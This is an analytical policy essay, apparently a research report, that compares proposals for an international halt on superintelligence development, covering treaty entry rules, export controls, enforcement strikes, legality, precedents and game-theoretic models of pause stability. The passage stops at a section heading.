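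Defenders of the halt replied that the governing body could relax the rules once researchers produced convincing evidence of safety, and that a safety team could ask it for more computing power in the meantime. One of them thought that a world that had carried out Plan A would need only two or three more steps to reach a full halt. The supporter of Plan A answered that the two plans would be much the same once the body began approving new development. So they mainly disagree about whether AI systems more capable than today's can safely help solve the alignment problem.

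The November draft lets its council relax the rules, but the conditions appear only in the paper. They include an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, broad agreement that its methods work, and a development project under worldwide monitoring. Because the council decides by consensus, either power could keep the halt in place after the other was satisfied. A country that was behind when the halt began might not want to lift it soon. The leading country could then either wait indefinitely for its rival's approval or give notice of withdrawal and surrender its chips.

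## How the 2025 drafts treat states that stay outside

Neither of MIRI's drafts requires every country to join before it takes effect. Both put pressure on the countries that stay out, first through trade and, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but let everyone else continue, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, which is far too soon for a halt that may have to last decades.

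Article I commits each member to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other members against superintelligence projects in non-party states. A member can comply by not interfering, and MIRI confirms that nobody has to enforce the ban against outsiders. But if a member tried to stay out of a strike by closing its airspace to bombers heading for an outsider's data centre, other members could accuse it of impeding them.

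The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires less of its nuclear-armed members, who promise only not to help others get nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel built them without joining the treaty, and humanity survived. The drafters wanted a stronger duty because they think a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

### Chips for members only

Article I also allows only members to own AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under Article VI, members can normally sell AI chips to each other as long as the treaty body tracks them, but any sale of AI chips or chipmaking machines to a non-member faces a "presumption of denial". The drafters are cautious about selling the machines even to members, because a country could join, build its own factories and then leave.

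Members would also need permission to sell outsiders non-AI chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. The 28-nanometre process dates from about 2011, and manufacturers use it for chips in phones, cars and internet routers. A strict treaty body could make it hard for outsiders to buy ordinary electronics. For a country with no AI industry, this would be a much stronger reason to join than losing access to AI chips.

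Outsiders could still rent computing power from monitored data centres in member states, although Scher and colleagues note that members could cut off this access too. In a post about non-parties, MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services developed outside the agreement, so that outside companies cannot undercut members' companies by skipping safety costs. Members would have to forbid their citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

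MIRI expects the chips that outsiders already own to wear out or become obsolete, but better training methods could make up for the loss. An outsider that lost a fifth of its chips each year could keep its effective capacity constant by cutting the computation needed for a given ability by a fifth each year. MIRI cites an estimate that this requirement has actually been falling by about two-thirds a year, so the outsider could maintain its capacity while improving its methods only about a fifth as fast. MIRI is probably right that a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. An embargo would have less effect on a country that already had a large stock of chips, and MIRI considers it vital that such countries join.

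### What a country gains by joining

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. According to MIRI, most countries with many advanced chips depend on one or both for trade and technology. A country that has a dispute with one can usually turn to the other, but not if both enforce the same embargo.

Scher and colleagues mainly offer members security and supervised access to AI infrastructure. A member could own and make chips "without a protective response from other states", which they call a positive incentive. This is a strange incentive, because the danger it removes comes from the coalition itself. Members would also be safer from other countries' superintelligence projects, but a successful halt would protect outsiders just as well.

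MIRI would add technical help for poorer countries and use of the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. It also wants richer members to pay more of the monitoring costs, which could otherwise deter small countries. The November draft partly does this, because only council members, initially the United States and China, pay for the regular budget. Under the September draft, every member would contribute on a scale based on the UN's. Neither draft guarantees poorer members a set amount of computing power, and access to computing power is a fairly weak reason to join as long as outsiders can rent it too.

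### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The closest precedent for the drafts' trade rules is the 1987 protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Such rules are meant to give countries a reason to join and to stop outsiders from benefiting from other countries' efforts without making their own, according to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note written for the plastics treaty talks.

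Under the protocol's *Article 4*, published by UNEP, members stopped importing the main controlled chemicals from non-parties in January 1990, a year after the protocol took effect, and stopped exporting to them in January 1993. Members also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and then ban imports of those products from non-parties, so an outsider could lose its market for refrigerators as well as refrigerants.

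OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains how a change in the accounting rules gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. The protocol capped each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If it made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party, its official consumption was 100 tonnes instead of 80, so it had to cut more at home. AI negotiators could adopt a similar rule by counting chips sold to non-members against the seller's allowance, since the November draft already allows the council to limit annual chip production.

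By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Duncan Brack concluded in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* that its trade provisions contributed significantly to attracting them. Brack also found that the negotiators later disagreed about the provisions' purpose. Some said they had mainly wanted to maximise participation, while others said the aim was to stop factories from moving to countries outside the protocol, and that wider participation was a side effect.

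Other factors made joining the protocol easier. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and financial help. Their ability to pay had been a major concern in the negotiations, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. The American chemical company DuPont had announced in 1986 that substitutes could be on sale within five years. The trade bans probably helped, but the number of members does not show by how much. An AI treaty would offer less in place of what it banned, because a country that gave up training more capable models could not buy a safe equivalent.

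MIRI's drafts also lack a useful exception found in the Montreal Protocol, which lets members trade with a non-party if their meeting finds that it fully complies with the controls and has supplied data to prove it. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* include one applying this rule to Colombia. Under MIRI's drafts, a country that obeyed every training limit without joining would face the same export rules as one racing to build superintelligence. A similar exception would help Taiwan, which could comply without becoming a member.

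### Article XII: from sanctions to force

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 for airstrikes on data centres in countries that refused to stop. Article XII of both drafts contains a similar threat, with more conditions. A member may act when it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, whether a member or a non-party, is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement or is about to. Neither draft defines credible evidence or requires anyone else to confirm it.

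The condition is also easier to meet than it sounds, because Article II assumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A training run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about three times that. In principle, a country that never joined could face military action for training a model no better than one its citizens already use.

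*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* allows members to take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging AI projects by cyberattack, seizing chip clusters and destroying hardware by military force. Any member may do this without asking the council beforehand. Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures. The draft lists trade restrictions or sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but does not specify how long members must wait for these to work.

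Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves it wide discretion. It may not use the operation as a pretext for taking territory, changing the regime or extracting resources, and it may not occupy land permanently.

The attacking state must also publish a statement at the start or as soon as security allows. The statement must explain the action's purpose, identify the targets, set conditions for stopping and promise to stop once they are met. The operation must end when the treaty body certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when inspectors verify that the target has surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

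The council reviews each operation afterwards. If it finds an attack unjustified, it can demand extra monitoring, take away the attacker's AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against the attacker. In the September draft, a majority of the fifteen-seat council could make that finding. In the November draft, the United States and China would have to agree, so either could block a finding against itself.

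The agreement treats a state that has left the same as one that never joined. Even after giving a year's notice and surrendering its chips, the state can still face Protective Actions if it starts building superintelligence. The drafters cite the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, which followed its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea, whereas the AI agreement would not bind a state that had left it.

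### Whether a strike would be lawful

The export rules raise few legal problems because they bind only members, though outsiders might challenge some of them under world trade law. Article XII is much harder to defend because, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a non-party that trains a large model has not violated the AI agreement.

Members can promise each other not to treat a Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. A state that stays outside has made no such promise, so it could defend itself and call on its allies. If China and the United States had joined and China bombed a data centre in a NATO country that had not, the United States would have promised China not to retaliate, but it would also have promised in the North Atlantic Treaty to treat an attack on that ally as an attack on itself.

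Members could not solve this by authorising each other to strike, because the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The drafters rely instead on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state may strike before an attack. Those who accept such strikes usually require that the threat be imminent, that nothing else could stop it and that the response be proportionate. According to a guide by the law firm ARROWS, *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, treaty law does not settle the question.

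Training an AI model is not an armed attack, and the developer may not intend to harm anyone. The drafters argue that superintelligence could arrive so quickly and do so much damage that states cannot safely wait. That may be a good reason to change the law, but it does not describe current law well. The Security Council condemned the strike on the Osirak reactor, although a reactor has a more obvious link to weapons than an AI model does.

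Security Council authorisation would be a much firmer legal basis for force, since the Council can approve force against any state. The drafters cite this power as a precedent for Article XII, although the UN Charter gives it to the Council and not to individual governments. A coalition led by the United States and China would include two of the five states with a veto. Requiring authorisation would settle most of the legal doubts, but Britain, France or Russia could then stay outside the treaty and veto any action against itself.

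### What Iran, Iraq and North Korea show

Scher cites historical precedents to argue that the plan is not totally unprecedented, but does not suggest that it would be easy. Scher and colleagues likewise write that a precedent shows a measure is feasible but does not mean it will work. The three main cases in the drafts' annotations support that modest claim.

Iran is a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that has been accused of cheating. The Security Council imposed sanctions on it, and in 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of its centrifuges. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and the Council then lifted most of the sanctions. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Sanctions probably helped produce the 2015 deal, and sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but neither settled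 the dispute permanently.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to keep its working centrifuges at two declared sites, Natanz and Fordow. The 2025 strikes hit both. The drafters present this as evidence that keeping equipment in a few places makes it easier to destroy if a country breaks its promises. A government deciding whether to declare its chip clusters might decide to hide them instead.

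Article XII forbids using Protective Actions as a pretext for regime change, but a conflict over a weapons programme can easily expand beyond its original aim. The 2026 war on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* warned that his death might harden Iran's resolve.

Iraq is the best example of outsiders dismantling a weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission supervised the destruction of its chemical weapons and long-range missiles. When Iraq obstructed the inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it in 1998. But the Security Council had ordered the inspections, and Iraq had just lost a war when they began. The inspectors left before the 1998 bombing and did not return for four years. The drafters' account ends there, before the United States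 invaded in 2003 over weapons that Iraq no longer had. The invasion shows the danger of letting each government decide what counts as credible evidence.

North Korea is the closest match to the kind of state the drafters fear most, because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. MIRI's post calls it a good example of how the world can deal with such a country, citing the crippling sanctions that followed. The drafters acknowledge in their annotations that those sanctions did not stop the programme. The non-proliferation regime has survived that failure, but by MIRI's reasoning a ban on superintelligence could not survive a single failure of this kind.

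All three countries were much weaker than the governments acting against them. Scher adds that a misaligned superintelligence would also kill the people who built it, but Article XII would add little deterrence for a government that already believed this.

### Escalation, mistakes and abuse

MIRI argues that Article XII would make war less likely. Governments that understood the danger might attack a superintelligence project even without a treaty, it says, and the agreement gives them inspections, talks and sanctions to try first. MIRI also prefers to state the threat openly, because it thinks this deters better and lets drafters set limits on it.

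MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. One reader commented that it would be very risky for the United States and China to fight each other over advanced AI, but much less risky for them to keep it from countries further behind. That seems right, but Article XII authorises the same measures against a nuclear power as against a small state.

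Strikes could also hurt more civilians than the drafters expected. They wrote that members could probably shut down data centres "without much collateral damage", so they did not require countries to build the centres away from cities. In 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Some Emirati banks reported outages afterwards, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

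Civilian and military work are often done in the same buildings. Google says the Pentagon uses its general public cloud as well as separate, isolated networks, and The Intercept (2026) found it hard to tell whether a given server holds a student's homework or air force research. Under the AI drafts, members would have to keep AI chips apart from other hardware, which would reduce this problem. States that stay outside would have no such duty, although their data centres would be among the most likely targets.

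A strike described as "protective" could still start a war. Legal experts writing for Just Security concluded that Iran's bombardment had undeniably begun an international armed conflict with both Gulf states, whether or not Iran had a right to attack. Most of the safeguards against escalation in the AI drafts are promises between members, and an outsider under attack would have no reason to follow them.

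Intelligence agencies could also make honest mistakes. Suppose 2 of every 100 large data centres outside the agreement are doing prohibited training. If the agencies correctly identify 90% of those and wrongly accuse 5% of the rest, they will accuse about five innocent sites for every two guilty ones. Inspectors could correct most of these errors if the accused country let them in.

A wrongly accused state outside the treaty would have few ways to show its innocence. Article XI lets members complain about misuse of Protective Actions and requires the accused member to respond within five days, but a non-party cannot bring a complaint. The drafters hope short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling before attacking, but admit that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The council may ask a non-party for information, but the non-party has no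 right to demand an inspection. Negotiators could add that right and forbid strikes while inspectors are working, except in a genuine emergency.

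## The joining rules compared on the same four situations

Eleven of the twelve proposals compared here date from 2023 to 2025. The other, Plan A, is from July 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

### Plan A and MIRI's 2026 summary

Plan A is a story, so its joining rule is part of the plot. By the late 2020s the US government wants to slow AI down but believes that doing so alone would give China a dangerous advantage. The president therefore proposes a joint regime, and China accepts. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains that the two countries then take control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit.

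*A short summary of AI 2040* describes a worldwide halt to all new training while governments negotiate, after which training resumes under shared rules. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper on how long such a pause can hold, lists the main dates as a deal in 2029, a pause with AI at the level of top human experts in 2035 and a restart in 2040. Its model assumes that both countries pause together, so neither gives up progress to a rival that is still advancing. A treaty would need a clause requiring both to pause together.

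Other countries join later as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules and receive data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. He considers this a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. But the plan also has China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly move in if the deal collapsed. At least Canada and Mongolia would therefore have to agree.

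The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other before agreeing to ban a new training method. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly accept a better design.

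In its May 2026 summary of the November draft, MIRI adds no joining rule and writes only that the international community would seek to "persuade the holdouts".

### The twelve proposals side by side

In the table, "commentary" marks what authors or organisers have said outside the proposal's operative terms. "Missing" means that the proposal does not address the situation, and "unclear" means that published descriptions do not settle the point.

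| Proposal | Who must join | What starts the halt | What is owed before then | Treatment of non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "All key actors", undefined | Immediate | Nothing | Missing |
| Yudkowsky's moratorium, 2023 | No particular state | Immediate; the US may go first | Nothing | Airstrikes on data centres |
| Multinational AGI Consortium, 2023 | Open to all; no state required | National moratoria | Missing | Export controls on chips and chipmaking |
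| Miotti and Wasil's treaty, 2023 | Any two states | 60 days after the second ratification | Missing | Missing; export controls and perhaps sanctions (commentary) |
| TAISC, 2023 | Unclear; the great powers (commentary) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| PauseAI's proposal, 2024–26 | US and China "crucial"; buy-in from all (2025) | A treaty, with no entry rule | Countries should pause now | Sanctions, perhaps force (commentary) |
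| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Nobody for Phase 0; "some countries" for Phase 1 (commentary) | National laws | Nothing | Sanctions (commentary) |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2024–25 | US and China (commentary) | A capability trigger | Audits and reports | Missing |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| MIRI's September 2025 draft | Open to all; no state required | Entry into force, undefined | Missing | Chip denial, sanctions, force |
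| MIRI's November 2025 draft | US and China (commentary) | Entry into force, undefined | Disclosures and talks in stages (commentary) | Chip denial, sanctions, force |
| Plan A, 2026 | US and China; others later | The deal between them | Missing | Chips for licensed customers only |

### The United States is ready and China is not

Miotti and Wasil's treaty is the only one of the twelve whose wording would clearly bind the United States in this situation. One other ratification, such as Britain's, would be enough, and China would have no obligations under the treaty.

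Both MIRI drafts lack an entry-into-force clause, and TAISC may lack one too, so when the treaty took effect would depend on which states had negotiated it. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a treaty enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. If China had taken part, the United States could ratify and continue training until China consented too. If the United States had negotiated only with its allies, they could bring the treaty into force without China. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves the same question open, but the answer would matter less until the treaty's trigger was met.

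Four plans would have the United States act under its own law, or at least allow it to. Congress could repeal such a law at any time, so the country would have stopped without owing anything to other states. What it should do next differs from plan to plan:

- Yudkowsky would have it seek agreements with other countries and threaten to bomb Chinese clusters.
- Hausenloy and colleagues would have it form a coalition and restrict China's access to chips.
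- ControlAI, which published *A Narrow Path*, would have it build pressure for a treaty.
- PauseAI would have it keep pausing and push for a treaty, with no date for giving up.

The Statement on Superintelligence leads to a similar result if Congress adopts its wording. Under the 2023 letter, the laboratories could stop voluntarily or conclude that not all key actors had agreed.

Plan A would not begin. It expects China to accept because China is behind. The critical essay puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that China would see itself as losing. The Plan A author who replied conceded that this would weaken China's reason to join, but added that if China caught up, the United States would have a stronger reason to join.

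### Both powers ratify, but another capable state does not

If France, home of the AI company Mistral, stayed out, Miotti and Wasil's treaty would bind the United States and China but would not stop them from selling AI chips to French companies.

Under the MIRI drafts, the default rule that protected the United States in the first situation gives France a veto if France helped negotiate the text. The two powers could avoid this by negotiating the November draft between themselves. TAISC would have the same problem if its final text had no entry clause.

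Once in force, either MIRI draft would cut France off from new AI chips, but the chips it already had might be enough for a training run as large as the biggest in 2025. At full speed, 20,000 H100s could complete one in under ten months. To stop it, the members would have to rely on sanctions or use Article XII against a nuclear-armed state.

Denial also assumes that the main suppliers are members. In its post on non-parties, MIRI argues that outsiders could not produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies. If South Korea stayed out, the coalition would be in a dispute with one of its own suppliers, because South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, together with the American company Micron, dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

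France's refusal to join would cause no immediate problem under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, since everyone could keep training until the trigger fired. American and Chinese companies would then have to stop unsafe training while French ones continued, and the treaty has no rule for that. The consortium would impose export controls, while *A Narrow Path* and PauseAI propose sanctions. Under Yudkowsky's plan, French data centres would face the threat of airstrikes. Under the 2023 letter, a French laboratory able to train at the frontier would count as a key actor, so its refusal would give the others a reason not to pause. American and Chinese laws based on the Statement on Superintelligence would remain in force but would not bind France.

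Under Plan A, the United States and China would tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, so France could get new chips only on American and Chinese terms. Plan A estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, but finding a French data centre would not give their inspectors a right to enter it.

### Only states without frontier developers ratify

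If only states without frontier developers joined, as in the example of New Zealand and Costa Rica, Miotti and Wasil's treaty would take effect but would not stop any frontier training runs. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would do little more, because its members' institutes would have no frontier developers to audit.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires two-thirds of the September agency's fifteen-seat council, or ten members, to be present. If none of the Security Council's five permanent members had joined, the agency could function only if all ten elected members attended every meeting. With fewer than ten member states, the council could never meet.

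The November draft would fail completely because its council would consist of two countries that had not joined, so nobody could appoint a director-general or pass a budget. Members would have 120 days to declare their chips, but the body meant to receive the declarations would not exist.

States without leading AI companies can still matter if they supply chipmaking equipment. If the Netherlands joined under the September draft, it would face a presumption against letting ASML sell its machines to non-members, including chipmakers in the United States. This is the only version of the situation in which small states could slow frontier AI development. Washington would probably put great pressure on the Dutch government long before that happened, and ASML makes key parts of its machines in California.

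The consortium, TAISC and *A Narrow Path* could have the opposite of their intended effect, because each includes a shared laboratory that may do more advanced work than national developers. A group of states with enough money and chips could use it to become a new frontier developer while the American and Chinese companies kept developing AI.

With only small states taking part, the remaining proposals would change very little. Laws based on Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* or the Statement on Superintelligence would restrict no leading company. PauseAI's treaty would lack the two countries it calls crucial. The 2023 letter asks laboratories to stop, but none of those laboratories would be in these states. Small states could not credibly make the threat Yudkowsky proposes, and Plan A does not start without the United States and China.

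### Both powers ratify, and a company moves its training abroad

An American company might respond to a halt by opening a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty and training there. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the clearest loophole, because its members promise to halt unsafe training "within their borders", and the subsidiary would be training outside them.

The MIRI drafts are much stricter. Article IV covers any entity within a member's jurisdiction but doesn't specify whether that includes a foreign subsidiary. The company would also have trouble taking its chips with it, because the text by Scher and colleagues requires a member to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, get the technical body's approval and allow inspectors to watch. If the company rented computing power in a member state, that data centre would be under supervision.

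MIRI wants the ban on assisting prohibited research to apply to researchers who go abroad, but the September text forbids only a "Party", meaning a member state, to assist it. Governments would have to extend the ban to their citizens abroad through national laws. MIRI also proposes funding safer research jobs for former AI developers, which would make them more expensive to recruit. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that member states could explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court could be a weak venue for prosecuting it, because neither the United States nor China is a member.

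Miotti and Wasil's treaty would let the company buy chips abroad but require members to ban the deployment and use of the resulting model. The company would lose its American and Chinese customers, which would deter most businesses but not one that sells to a foreign army.

Under *A Narrow Path*, American regulators could prosecute the company's staff or dissolve the parent company. The consortium would keep new chips away from the host country, and PauseAI's supply-chain controls could do the same. Offline licensing could also disable chips already there. Yudkowsky anticipates relocation in his plan and would treat the new data centre as a target. It is unclear what TAISC would do.

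The 2023 letter addresses laboratories, so a laboratory that had promised to pause would break its promise by training in any country. National laws based on the Statement on Superintelligence would cover a foreign subsidiary only if legislators wrote them that way. Under Plan A, a company without a licence would have to find chips among the 1.5% that inspectors had missed. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a hidden Chinese project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with that many chips. A single company would presumably need longer.

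### Four proposals call both powers essential, and none makes it a condition

PauseAI, the Existential Risk Observatory, Scher and colleagues, and the AI Futures Project, who wrote four of the twelve proposals, treat American and Chinese participation as essential. Miotti and Wasil come close to this position in their companion paper, as does Bilge in his public remarks.

None of the twelve proposals is known to require particular named states to join. Miotti and Wasil wrote the only known entry clause, and any two countries can satisfy it. The November draft comes closest to requiring named states, because its council and inspections need both powers, but its training ban could still bind one without the other. Scher and colleagues say they did not want to take "a preemptive stand" on which countries would sit on the council, which may be why they also left participation to negotiators.

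Several authors rely on pressure instead of a joining condition. Yudkowsky relies on force. Both MIRI drafts combine force with denying chips to outsiders, while the consortium and Plan A use control over chips. PauseAI and Miotti, speaking about *A Narrow Path*, mention sanctions, and PauseAI does not rule out military action. The 2023 letter, the Statement on Superintelligence and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty have neither a joining condition nor a penalty for outsiders. Denying chips works best once the United States and China have both joined, so it is a poor substitute for a rule that gets them to join together.

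### A model entry clause

Three sentences would be enough to make both powers' ratification a condition. As an illustration, negotiators could write:

> This Agreement enters into force on the thirtieth day after both the United States of America and the People's Republic of China have deposited instruments of ratification with the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Any other State may ratify or accede at any time, and the Agreement enters into force for it on that day or on the thirtieth day after its own deposit, whichever is later. The time limits in Article V run, for each State, from the day on which the Agreement enters into force for that State.

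The clause fits MIRI's November draft with the least change. Negotiators could add it to Article XV, on withdrawal and duration, without deleting anything, because the council and inspection rules are already written on the assumption that both countries are members. The clause's third sentence also gives countries that join later their own 120 days to gather and declare their chips.

In Miotti and Wasil's treaty the edit would be even shorter, since negotiators would only have to name the United States and China instead of requiring "two" ratifications. But both countries would then have to obey the cap before any agency could inspect either of them. Negotiators could add the same three sentences to the September draft, but each country could then block the treaty at the start and would afterward have one vote in fifteen on its council, so the two would probably demand a different council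 first.

With this clause in the November draft, the United States could ratify before China and remain free to train. France could not stop the agreement from taking effect by refusing to join, even if it had helped negotiate it. Ratifications from small states would signal support but bind nobody until both the United States and China had ratified. A company that moved abroad would face the same rules as before, because an entry clause does not change where the ban applies.

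## Whether requiring rivals to join makes a pause more likely

A clause that names the United States and China makes a pause more likely if both governments would accept a joint halt and mainly fear stopping alone. It does little if either would rather keep racing. A small example from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, shows why, and why a pause would then depend heavily on inspectors.

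### Two states, four outcomes

Suppose two states must each decide whether to halt or continue advanced AI development. The table gives one state's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival halts | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| State halts | 3 | 0 |
| State continues | 4, or 2 if winning the race is itself dangerous | 1 |

If continuing alone is worth 4, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing, no matter what the other does, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each by halting together.

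If continuing alone is worth only 2, each state does best by copying its rival. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. A state that believes its rival will halt with probability *p* should halt when 3*p* is greater than 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one half. Two states that both want a joint halt can still race because neither is confident enough that the other will halt.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the winner might lose control of what it built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds the older dangers that the United States could lose the race or provoke a war that turns nuclear. It also argues that so far only the United States seems to be promoting the idea of such a race. That would make China easier to bring into a treaty, although a government can race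 without announcing it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the expected payoff of racing falls from 4 to below 3 if a catastrophe is more than about 6.7 points worse than a safe win. Halting alone is already 4 points worse than a safe win, so a government need not consider extinction to reach this figure, though it does have to believe the 15% estimate.

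Roussel and colleagues also find that a race is hardest to avoid when two states are nearly level, because each can hope to win by cutting corners on safety. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races to overtake it. They think governments' fear of losing control of AI is growing, which would make a moratorium more stable. But their evidence comes largely from open letters and opinion polls, and presidents may see the danger differently. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

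### When the treaty binds only after both ratify

Suppose a treaty takes effect only once both states have ratified it. If either refuses, neither has to halt, so both presumably continue and each gets a payoff of 1.

If its rival ratifies, a state gets a payoff of 3 by ratifying and 1 by refusing. If its rival refuses, it gets 1 either way. Ratifying therefore never does worse than refusing. The treaty takes effect only if both states ratify, so it cannot leave one halting alone, and a state that refuses cannot count on its rival halting without it. The payoffs from ratifying and refusing are the same in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, so both governments have a reason to ratify even if they disagree about the danger. For example, Washington might think continuing alone is worth 4 while Beijing thinks it is worth 2.

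Both states could also refuse to ratify. A state that is sure its rival will refuse gains nothing by ratifying, so two pessimistic governments might leave the treaty unratified for years. In practice, ratifying also has drawbacks, such as a fight in the US Senate. If they amount to a loss of 0.1 points, ratifying is worthwhile whenever the chance that the rival will ratify is above 5%. That threshold is much lower than the 50% a state needs before it halts without a treaty, and this is the main advantage of the condition.

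### The temptation moves to cheating

In the prisoner's dilemma, a member that secretly continued after the treaty took effect would still get a payoff of 4 instead of 3. The entry clause only ensures that both states have promised to halt, so it cannot prevent this.

If inspectors catch a cheating state in time, both states resume and get 1. With a probability *d* of being caught, cheating is worth 4 − 3*d* on average, which is less than 3 when *d* is above one third. This threshold depends heavily on the value of winning the race. If winning were worth 10, inspectors would have to catch more than 78% of cheats. When inspectors miss a cheat, the honest member gets 0, so the promise that a state never does worse by ratifying holds only if the inspections work. In the trust dilemma, a cheating state would get 2, less than it gets by complying, so inspectors mainly have to reassure each side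 that the other sees the matter the same way.

In an AI pause between two powers, each side's threat to resume training if the other cheats is credible. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, contrasts the Kyoto Protocol with world trade rules. A country that missed its Kyoto target was supposed to make a larger cut in the next period, under a new limit that it would have to approve itself. Under trade rules, the injured party does the punishing. When the United States kept illegal steel tariffs in 2003, the European Union prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. An AI pause is closer to the trade case, because a state that catches its rival cheating will want to resume training anyway, for a payoff of 1 instead of the 0 it gets by pausing alone, but resuming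 ends the pause.

This threat weakens over time. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, countries keep adding computing power during a pause, so a secret project could catch up faster as the pause goes on. In the paper's main example, a follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. The less time a country has to respond, the more it must spend on monitoring. After about 19 months, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out a voluntary pause from the start. The inputs are assumptions from a scenario, so these figures are not forecasts. Still, Plan A's pause lasts five years, much longer than any of these periods. Even a treaty with a perfect entry clause would need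 cheaper monitoring or limits on new chips to last that long.

### A third state and an any-two rule

Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would take effect once any two countries ratified it. Suppose the United States, China and Britain can all join, and Britain's AI industry is too small to change the payoffs. The table shows the American payoff under the draft's rule and under one that requires both the United States and China to ratify.

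| Who else ratifies | Any two states: US ratifies | Any two states: US refuses | US and China required: US ratifies | US and China required: US refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and Britain | 3 | 4 or 2 | 3 | 1 |
| China only | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Britain only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the any-two rule, the United States can end up with a payoff of 0, because if it ratifies after Britain, it must halt while China remains free to continue. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would also do better to stay out when Britain and China join, since continuing alone would give it a payoff of 4.

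If Britain ratifies, the American payoffs are the same as in the table without a treaty. Once one small state has ratified, a great power that ratifies is bound even if its rival does not ratify. The treaty then protects neither power more than a promise to halt alone would.

If a treaty requires only the United States and China to join before it takes effect, a third state able to build frontier AI could catch up while those two pause. Requiring that state to join as well would protect them from this, but it would also let a third government keep the treaty from taking effect by refusing to join.

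### What research on environmental treaties has found

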